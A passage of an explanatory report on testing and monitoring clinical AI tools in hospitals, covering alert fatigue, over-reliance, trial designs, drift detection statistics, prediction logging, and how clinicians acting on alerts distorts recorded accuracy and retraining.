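Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda measured how often clinicians ignored alerts by tracking the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, the most serious kind. At first the rate in the AI group was 35% to 40%, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

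With coaching, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved at first but then slipped back. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts from that trial to be appropriate or mostly appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them.

San Diego sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not have the right chart open. It also kept the number of alerts low. COMPOSER gives no risk score when a patient's data looks too different from its training data, and each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a response.

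The opposite problem is over-reliance, or accepting wrong output. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people listed in their final answers, so people had barely filtered out the wrong ones. Clinicians should be better at spotting wrong output, but they can also accept it. In the Penda trial, experts judged 4.2% of red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

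A hospital can measure over-reliance before launch by asking clinicians to assess past cases and showing them the model's output for a random half. The set must include cases that the model got wrong. If clinicians are right about 80% of those cases without the output and 60% with it, the output causes one additional error for every five such cases. The hospital can compare that harm with the gain on cases the model gets right.

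Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practice. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at centers in Poland. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

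Clinicians at Penda, by contrast, may have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group. But those clinicians still had the tool, so the result doesn't show how they would perform without it. A hospital can test this by recording clinicians' performance before launch and again during planned periods without the tool's output, with a second clinician checking the work.

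### Designs a hospital can afford

The choice of outcome largely determines how long a study takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomizes patients needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. Detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% takes about 4,070 patients per group. The two San Diego departments would need nearly three years to see that many. Detecting a rise from 60% to 68% in the share of patients who get antibiotics within an hour takes only about 560 per group, or less than five months. A cluster-randomized trial in Thailand found a difference of about that size, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*.

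Most hospitals will therefore have to measure a step in care, such as time to antibiotics, and track deaths mainly as a safety check. This is reasonable when good evidence links the step to survival, but less so when the step is writing better notes, as Penda's results show. Hospitals should also count harms to patients without the condition, such as unnecessary antibiotics, which Boussina and colleagues did not measure.

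| Design | Example | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the periods before and after launch | COMPOSER | Seasons, other changes in care, more mild cases |
| Start at different times in different places | A deterioration alert at 19 US hospitals | Early starters may differ from late ones |
| Randomize clinicians | AI Consult | Colleagues share advice, and small groups can be uneven |
| Randomize patients | The sepsis flag with a pharmacist | Staff may treat control patients differently after seeing other patients' alerts |

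A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. A hospital often installs a sepsis alert because it is worried about sepsis, and the same worry leads to training and new staff, which could improve outcomes without the alert. At least a year of earlier data and a comparison ward that doesn't get the alerts help separate the alert's effect from those other changes.

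A staggered start provides that comparison, because wards still waiting show what would have happened without the tool. The 19 hospitals in the table introduced an alert for deteriorating ward patients, and remote nurses checked the scores. Taj and colleagues report that patients who triggered the alert had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started. If the hospital draws lots for the order in which wards start, the wards with the keenest staff can't all go first. The analysis must still allow for changes over time, since more patients have the alert later in the study.

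Randomizing individual patients gives the clearest answer for the fewest patients. The software can show or hide each patient's alert at random, and the hospital already has the records to compare the results. Staff who learn from the alerts may then improve everyone's care, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Randomizing clinicians reduces this problem but requires more patients, because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinician, the required number grows by a factor of

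1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same clinician. In the Penda trial, m was about 91. Even a correlation of 0.01 would nearly double the number of patients needed.

Some patients go without alerts while nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in a silent run. Few hospitals can train every ward at once, so some patients would have to wait anyway. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and someone outside the project should be able to stop it if one group does clearly worse.

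### Whether another hospital's trial applies

A trial measures the effect of adding a model to a particular way of working. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI mostly replaced the second of two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save and adding AI might increase the work. A US hospital could still find more cancers with AI, but MASAI did not compare AI with a single reader.

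The effect of AI also depends on how well a hospital already performs. Swedish radiologists recalled about 1.5% of women who did not have cancer, with or without AI. The Grampian service recalled 5.0% of all women, nearly all of whom must have been free of cancer. The same software could have a different effect on readers who recall more women, and its scores could shift on Grampian's machines, as Mia's did. For sepsis, a hospital that already gives the recommended treatments to 90% of patients has much less to gain than San Diego, which gave them to about half.

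A trial tests both the AI and the people who respond to its output. A hospital that buys a deterioration alert without paying for nurses to check it has no reason to expect the results of the 19-hospital study. The same applies to leaving out the pharmacist used in the sepsis trial or the coaching provided at Penda. The necessary care must also be available. Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer.

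Even sites in one organization can differ, as the two San Diego departments did. Results were more consistent across Penda's 16 clinics, where 14 estimates favored the tool, but all the clinics belonged to one private urban network and used the same records system. Agweyu and colleagues say that the effects might differ in rural or public clinics, and that clinics with lower standards of care might benefit more.

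Before relying on a trial, a hospital should compare its staffing, usual care, baseline results and equipment with those at the trial sites. It should also check which model version the trial tested; both Penda studies, for example, used GPT-4o. If the main differences are in equipment, a local accuracy test may be enough. If the hospital would use different staff or replace a different step in care, it should randomize its launch, or at least stagger it.

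## Monitoring for drift after the model goes live

A model that helped patients at launch can get worse later, as scanners, laboratory kits, patients and clinical habits change. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN nationwide to estimate which patients are likely to be hospitalized or die. Between 2016 and 2021, its sensitivity, PPV and false-positive rate all got worse, with pronounced changes during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. One likely cause was that the combined rate of admissions and deaths fell, so fewer of the patients it flagged were admitted or died.

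A hospital can look for drift in the model's inputs, its outputs and its accuracy. It can check inputs and outputs as soon as the model runs, but a change in them doesn't show that the predictions have got worse. Measuring accuracy does show this, but the hospital has to wait for labels. A radiologist's report may arrive within the hour, a sepsis label within days or weeks, and the label for a one-year risk of admission only after a year.

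### Changes in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how much one input has changed. It compares the share of patients in each category now with the share in a reference period, such as the silent run. Numerical inputs such as age have to be divided into bands first. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, give the formula as

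PSI = Σ (O<sub>i</sub> − E<sub>i</sub>) × ln(O<sub>i</sub> / E<sub>i</sub>),

where O<sub>i</sub> is the share in category i now and E<sub>i</sub> is its share in the reference period. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no real change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a large one.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans came from scanner A and 20% from scanner B during the silent run, and each scanner now supplies half. Then

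PSI = (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275 = 0.42,

which is well above the customary alarm level. A move to 60/40 would give 0.20, and a move to 70/30 only 0.05.

The shares have to be proportions, not percentages. Lu and colleagues' worked example uses percentages, which makes the result 100 times too large. Their index for the change in the ages of US cancer patients between 2000 and 2016 should be about 0.03, not 2.96.

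The index is also unreliable for small samples. With k bands, n new patients and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/n. For ten age bands and 50 patients a week, that is 0.18. A small hospital should therefore use fewer bands or wait until it has a month of data. If a category is new, such as the hospital's first scanner of a certain make, the formula gives infinity. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues use in their software, avoids this because it lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). In the scanner example it is 0.27.

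Input monitoring worked as intended at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a change in results from a blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Staff traced it to a new test kit Clalit had introduced in March (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025, *A global log for medical AI*). The change built up slowly, probably because the model uses each patient's last result and many patients had not yet had another test.

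Clalit then calculated how much the new kit had affected the predictions. After 18 months, the predicted risk was off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. Few patients would have received different care as a result. But the input that triggered the alarm was one of the model's less important ones, and the same change in an important input could have done much more damage.

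The hospital should also track how often each input is missing and how old the recorded values are. Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. BEACON had partly learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A clinician could therefore be reassured by a falling score that meant only that nobody had tested the patient recently. Most of this effect did not show up in earlier evaluations of the model because the developers had excluded periods with missing measurements.

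### Changes in the outputs

The simplest output to watch is the share of patients the model flags. During the pandemic, one hospital had to switch off its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled, according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024). Scores can also change without crossing the alert threshold, so it helps to compare their whole distribution with that of the reference period.

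A two-sample test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F<sub>old</sub>(x) − F<sub>new</sub>(x)|.

Here F(x) is the share of patients who score x or lower. With n reference scores and m new scores, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D is greater than about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). For 1,000 reference scores and 200 scores from this week, the limit is 0.105. If 60% of the reference patients scored 20 or lower and only 48% of this week's patients did, D is at least 0.12, which triggers an alarm.

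This kind of test can detect a change of equipment. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a study of a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays, reports a p-value of 0.41 without drift and below 0.001 when the images came from another manufacturer's machines. Accuracy also fell on those images.

With very large samples, though, almost any difference is statistically significant. For 20,000 old and 20,000 new scores, the limit for D is only 0.014. When Lu and colleagues compared US cancer patients in different years, most differences were significant, but all were small. A large hospital should therefore set a minimum size for a change that matters, as well as a significance level.

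A control chart is better for tracking one number over time, such as the weekly alert rate. The hospital calculates the rate's average μ and standard deviation σ during a stable period, and investigates any week outside μ ± 3σ. If the model scores 1,000 patients a week and normally flags 5% of them, σ is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 percentage points, and the limits are 2.9% and 7.1%.

Small, lasting changes can stay inside these limits for months. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds them sooner by adding up the weekly deviations:

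S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − k).

Here x<sub>t</sub> is this week's rate, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. A mirror-image sum detects falls in the rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual settings as k = σ/2, with an alarm when the sum passes 4σ.

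If the alert rate rises from 5% to 6% and stays there, the sum grows by about 0.65 points a week and passes the limit of 2.8 in the fifth week. The three-sigma chart would take about 13 weeks on average to detect the same rise.

Zamzmi and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, also used these charts on images. They used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then plotted each day's average similarity to the training images. In simulations, the chart detected a change from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. Simple measures such as average brightness failed even to distinguish chest X-rays from other X-rays. These were large changes, and the simulations don't show how soon the charts would detect a software upgrade like the one in Grampian.

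### How many false alarms to expect

A hospital that tests 50 inputs every week at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year, even when nothing has changed. Staff would soon ignore them. Testing each input at the 0.1% level instead cuts the number to about 2.6 a year, but only larger changes will then trigger an alarm.

Control charts also produce too many false alarms when they track many inputs. A CUSUM chart with the usual settings produces a false alarm about once in 168 weeks if the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed, so fifty such charts would produce one every three or four weeks. It is better to chart perhaps ten inputs that strongly influence the score and look at the rest only when something else seems wrong.

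Charts based on too little data are particularly prone to false alarms. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women in successive 18-day periods. The CUSUM reached 0.231 in February 2026, just above its warning level of 0.225, and then fell. They think small numbers of patients caused the spike. They had also estimated the normal variation from only two 18-day periods, so the warning level was uncertain.

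### Waiting for evidence on accuracy

Accuracy is slow to measure because only patients with the condition count toward sensitivity. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. It needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

patients with the condition. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 109. A hospital with ten cases a month would need 11 months to collect them, and more if the original 80% was itself a rough estimate. A collapse from 80% to 60% takes only 29 cases, or about three months.

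A small hospital can use accuracy figures to detect a collapse in a model's performance but not a gradual decline. Treating the patients whom the model flags may also distort these figures.

The alarm level should reflect how much decline in performance the hospital can tolerate. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer model that could stay in use only if its AUROC remained within 0.10 of the validated figure and every demographic group was within 20% of the others. Setting such limits in advance is sensible, but these are loose, because a model validated at an AUROC of 0.80 could drop to 0.70 before anyone had to act.

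Some models stay accurate through considerable change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports on a live tool that predicts blood-culture results. From October 2021 to September 2022, control charts of the tool's AUROC and two other measures raised no alarms. Its patients that year included 328 with COVID-19, which was absent from its training data.

### Whether accuracy or input tests notice drift first

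Tests on a model's inputs and outputs usually detect drift first, and sometimes they are the only tests that do. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, using a model for detecting 14 findings. The model's average AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the difference after a delay.

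The steady AUROC could mean that the model was still performing well, or that averaging across findings had hidden a problem. Kore and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites. Average scores changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings changed more. A hospital should therefore track the model's performance on each important finding separately.

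The tests also needed a lot of images. With 4,000 images, the combined test detected an artificial 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it detected none of the increases tried. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000, by which time drift would already have affected many patients.

A harmless change may also set off an early alarm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or changing the contrast, and ran them through two public models. A test on the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of conditions, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%.

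They then changed the internal representation in a way that could not affect the outputs. The first test raised an alarm all six times, although no patient's result would have changed. The second test never raised one. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the probabilities would worsen. The representation test best predicted the loss of AUROC, so a hospital has some reason to keep both. Both models were weak on these images even before the alterations, and real equipment changes may have different effects.

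Real patient records show the same mismatch. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for the patient's presenting complaint was above the customary limit of 0.25 in all but one quarter, so a hospital using that limit would have had an almost continuous alarm for six years.

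Over those years the mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the original data. But the average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the forecast of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. So the alarm correctly signalled a change, but it couldn't show that the problem was in the predicted risks rather than the ranking.

The Toronto study *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also checked whether the shifts it detected had hurt accuracy. It used records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. It detected shifts by comparing the distribution of the model's outputs between two groups of patients, which required no labels.

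The method detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two existing tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots), and the method detected both changes. The AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower after each change. A hospital that only asks its laboratory about new kits would miss changes in how often doctors order existing tests.

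The length of the comparison period also affected whether a shift was detected. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift from COVID-19 when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. All of these results came from a simulation on past records, and the best settings may differ elsewhere.

### Two hospitals where the AUROC held

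*Longitudinal Model Shifts* is the strongest counterexample to the idea that models inevitably decay. The study came largely from Dedalus HealthCare, the company that developed the models, and used past records from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes center. Each had its own models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. The AUROC of all six models did not change significantly from year to year, over four years at the community hospital and three at the heart and diabetes center.

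Calibration was less stable. At the community hospital, it changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. At the heart center, it changed slightly for sepsis. This may be partly because the sepsis and delirium labels come from billing codes, and coding habits change, while the kidney injury label comes from laboratory values.

The alert rates showed the clearest difference between the hospitals.

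| Sepsis model | First test year | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Community hospital: patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.66% |
| Community hospital: patients flagged | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Heart center: patients with sepsis | 3.70% | 3.89% |
| Heart center: patients flagged | 12.8% | 12.8% |

At the community hospital, staff would have received 45% more sepsis alerts although sepsis had not increased. The study nevertheless found no significant loss of net benefit in any year and concluded that the models remained as useful as before.

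That conclusion depends on giving false alerts little weight. The sepsis threshold at the community hospital was a predicted risk of 2.67%, at which 36 false alerts cancel the benefit of one true alert. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients therefore reduce net benefit only as much as losing about 1.5 true alerts would. Nurses who have to answer them might weigh them differently. A hospital that tracked only AUROC and net benefit would have missed a large increase in work, which a weekly count of alerts would have shown.

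### Monitoring each site separately

Different trends at two hospitals can cancel out or disappear when a maker or hospital group pools their data. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients a week at each of ten hospitals and flags 5% of them. At one hospital, a scanner upgrade doubles the rate to 10%. The pooled rate rises to only 5.5%, which is below the three-sigma limit of 5.65% for 10,000 patients. The limit on that hospital's own chart is 7.1%, so the 10% rate would exceed it in the first week.

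In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. They used a model that predicts from breast MRI scans whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumor. They divided the data into four sites, added artificial drift to the scores, and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the pooled data and to each site separately.

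| Monitoring method | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of drift detected | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled | 91% | 55% | 67.1% |
| Each site, compared with its first live data | 76% | 66% | 68.5% |
| Each site, compared with a pooled reference | 63% | 90% | 72.3% |
| Each site, with a reference that adapts over time | 71% | 82% | 74.3% |
| Each site, compared with its own earlier data | 75% | 86% | 77.4% |

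The F1 score combines the other two measures and is high only when both are. Site-level monitoring scored 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points higher than pooled monitoring, depending on the reference data. It found more of the drift but raised more false alarms. The evidence is limited because one site had only 18 test scans and 14 reference scans, and results varied widely between runs. But it is consistent with the arithmetic above and with the German results.

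The table also suggests that a hospital should use a long period of its own earlier data as the reference, rather than the first few live scans, which are too small a sample. A reference that is continually updated can absorb a slow decline until the decline looks normal. Rafael-Palou and colleagues updated their reference only when the test found no drift.

A group of hospitals can combine its sites' alarms to help judge whether a problem is local or shared. Rafael-Palou and colleagues calculate the share of sites that have an alarm at the same time. An alarm at only one site in ten probably has a local cause, while alarms at all ten may mean that the maker changed the model.

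### Comparing AI results with radiology reports

Radiologists report on almost every scan, so radiology has a ready source of approximate labels. The American College of Radiology launched a registry called Assess-AI in 2024 to use these reports for monitoring. Each site sends in the AI's results, details of the scan and patient, and the report with identifying information removed. A language model then extracts a finding from the report, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the skull, and the registry counts how often it matches the AI's result.

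The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the extracted answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledge that language models can make mistakes. The fee is $1,500 to $12,500, based on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organizations new to the college's registries.

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a dashboard that shows each site's monthly agreement rate for each AI product next to the national rate. If disagreements increase, staff can trace the cases back to the original scans. The dashboard's gray lines mark the 95% confidence interval of the national average, so a site can fall outside them even when the product is working well there. If an update makes the product worse everywhere, the national rate falls too, so each site should also compare its rate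 with its own past rates.

Agreement rates are misleading for rare findings, as they were for clinicians marking notes. If 5% of scans show bleeding, a model that never flags anything agrees with a perfect radiologist 95% of the time. Sites need to calculate agreement separately for scans the radiologist reported as positive and those reported as negative.

The more serious weakness is that the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. Suppose the AI misses ten bleeds. Radiologists reading on their own would report eight of them, and the registry would record eight disagreements. If the AI's negative result leads them to report only four, the registry records only four disagreements. The AI then seems to miss half as many bleeds, even though more patients go undiagnosed.

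The hospital can reduce this problem by recording whether the radiologist opened the AI's result before finishing the report. It can also have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result or the first report. The sample must include scans that both the AI and the first radiologist passed as normal, because abnormalities they both missed don't show up as disagreements.

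### Keeping a record of every prediction

The hospital can only run these checks if it has saved the model's inputs and outputs. Noori and colleagues propose a standard record called MedLog, with one entry each time a model runs. Each entry has nine fields, which cover what the hospital already logged in the silent run, plus the user, the model's internal steps and any feedback. The software writes the first part of the entry when the model starts, so a failed run is still recorded, and it can add the outcome months later.

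MedLog was tested in four hospital systems. In Bern, its logs showed that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms. At Mount Sinai in New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions by Epic's tool for missed appointments. For evening appointments, the tool predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. The logged department names suggested a possible reason, since women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments and only 5.9% of the others. Evening appointments were just 0.07% of the total, so overall figures would not have revealed the problem.

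The record is also useful for language-model tools, which have no simple score to chart. At the University of California San Diego, a language model answers questions about patients' records for a mandatory report on sepsis care, and the software asks it each question several times. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall but only 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection. A drop in agreement after an update would be an early warning, and detecting it requires no labels.

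Noori and colleagues expect a hospital using MedLog to produce gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. To reduce this, they suggest storing a reference to each image instead of a copy, and keeping full detail only during pilots and after updates. If the hospital saves only unusual cases, it can't measure how the model performs on ordinary ones. The log also misses chatbots that staff use on their own phones. Nor can it establish whether a model's output changed what doctors did. The chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% at other times, but the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

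### A minimum monitoring plan

Monitoring often fails because nobody is responsible for it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, takes its title from this problem. The plan should assign each measure to a named person, with a deputy for absences. The roles and alarm levels below are examples, and each hospital should adjust them to its patient numbers.

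| What to measure | How often | Alarm level | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible patients with a score, missing inputs and age of test results | Daily | Under 99% scored, or twice the usual share of missing or old inputs | Data engineer |
| PSI for about ten important inputs | Monthly | 0.25, or a lower level if the silent run was very stable | Data scientist |
| New scanner software, test kits, codes or model versions | At every change | Any change that nobody has tested | Head of the department that makes the change |
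| Alert rate and average score, for each site and scanner | Weekly | Outside three sigma, or CUSUM above 4σ | Clinical lead for the model |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, with important subgroups | Quarterly, and after any other alarm | Below the pass mark from the local test | Clinical lead and statistician |
| For language-model tools, a random sample of outputs that clinicians mark | Monthly, and after every update | Any serious error, or a clear rise in the error rate | Clinical lead for the tool |

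The alert-rate row shows how to keep false alarms manageable. A hospital with five scanners would have five weekly charts. Across all five, the three-sigma rule would give about 0.7 false alarms a year and the CUSUM rule about 1.5, a total of about two, which is few enough for someone to investigate each one properly. Charting the average scores as well would roughly double that total, which is still manageable.

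A hospital with too few cases to measure accuracy every quarter can pool them over a longer period and report the margin of error each time. It should monitor the alert rate and the list of changes more closely, since these don't depend on the number of ill patients. The plan should also state who can switch the model off while staff investigate an alarm, because the clinical lead may be away when the alert rate doubles.

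## Measuring accuracy when clinicians act on the output

A model's recorded accuracy can drop after launch because the model has drifted or because its alerts are helping patients. If an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the record shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

### Why a useful model can look worse

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate if nobody saw the model's output. The model flags 200 patients, including 70 of those 100, and treatment prevents half of the 70 deteriorations.

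| Per 1,000 patients | If nobody acted on the alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 65 |
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 70 | 35 |
| Flagged, and stay well | 130 | 165 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorate | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |
| PPV | 35% | 17.5% |

The model is as good as it was before launch, but it would now fail a requirement that one alert in five be correct. In general, if acting on the alerts prevents a share e of the deteriorations among flagged patients,

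recorded PPV = PPV × (1 − e)

recorded sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − e) / (1 − sensitivity × e).

If treatment prevented all of these deteriorations, both figures would fall to zero. If clinicians followed only a fifth of the alerts, as they did with the most serious alerts in the later Penda trial, e would be about 0.1 and the recorded PPV would be 31.5%. The distortion therefore grows with clinicians' trust in the model.

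In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect for a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and recorded PPV by about 65%. They warn that such errors might lead a hospital to update or abandon an effective model.

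The negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who stay well, remains reliable if the model influences care only through its alerts. It is 770 out of 800 in both columns of the example. The hospital has to include all unflagged patients, whatever treatment they received. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that the figure is too high if the hospital calculates it only among patients who received a particular treatment.

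The other accuracy figures can't show whether the model is working. A second hospital would have the same records as those in the table if only 65 of its patients were going to deteriorate, the model flagged 35 of them along with 165 others, and treatment had no effect. To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to find out what would have happened to the flagged patients without the alerts.

### What retraining on these records does

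Retraining is the usual response to falling accuracy, but it can cause harm when clinicians act on the model's alerts. Suppose the model gives the 200 flagged patients a predicted risk of 35% and everyone else about 4%, and raises an alert at 20%. The hospital retrains it on the records from after launch, in which only 17.5% of the flagged patients deteriorated. The new model gives similar patients a risk of 17.5%, so none of them triggers an alert. As a result, 100 patients deteriorate, compared with 65 under the old model. Retraining again on the records from this period without alerts would bring the alerts back.

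Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that understates a patient's untreated risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the model might settle at 30%. That prediction would be correct for the treatment given, but the treatment would be milder than a patient with a 50% untreated risk needs.

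Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.

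One model can also make another less accurate. In the second scenario, the hospital used a model for kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model learned from altered records and lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The responses to alerts were simulated, and the losses at a real hospital would depend on how often clinicians acted and how well the treatment worked. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which patients a model's predictions affected, which a hospital can do with a prediction log.

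Later work suggests that the damage may not show up in the AUROC. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false positives while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. The full history also has the advantage of including patients from before the launch.

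Language-model tools can contaminate their own training data even when no treatment is involved. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes models that write radiology reports and are trained on reports from earlier versions. By the fourth generation, detection of conditions such as an enlarged heart had fallen toward zero, although the models still read real X-rays. Standard quality measures looked stable or improved. A hospital that may later train a model on its notes or reports should therefore mark the ones AI drafted.

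### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The distortion is in the opposite direction when clinicians withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies after the team stops treatment, the prediction counts as correct even though treatment might have saved the patient.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

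Suppose 50 patients have slow tumors and 50 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 30 patients with slow tumors and 20 with fast ones survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 10 of the patients with fast tumors survive. The policy causes ten more deaths within six months, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more in survival.

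van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC will stay the same or rise whenever clinicians treat only patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms nobody. If everyone received the treatment before, the policy hurts those who lose an effective treatment. The proof requires that clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that treatment now depends on a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It does not depend on how accurate the model was before launch, so a good external validation offers no protection.

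Under the same conditions, a change in AUROC reveals whether the policy helped, but only to someone who knows how clinicians treated patients before.

| Patients treated before | Patients treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those at low risk | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
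| No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

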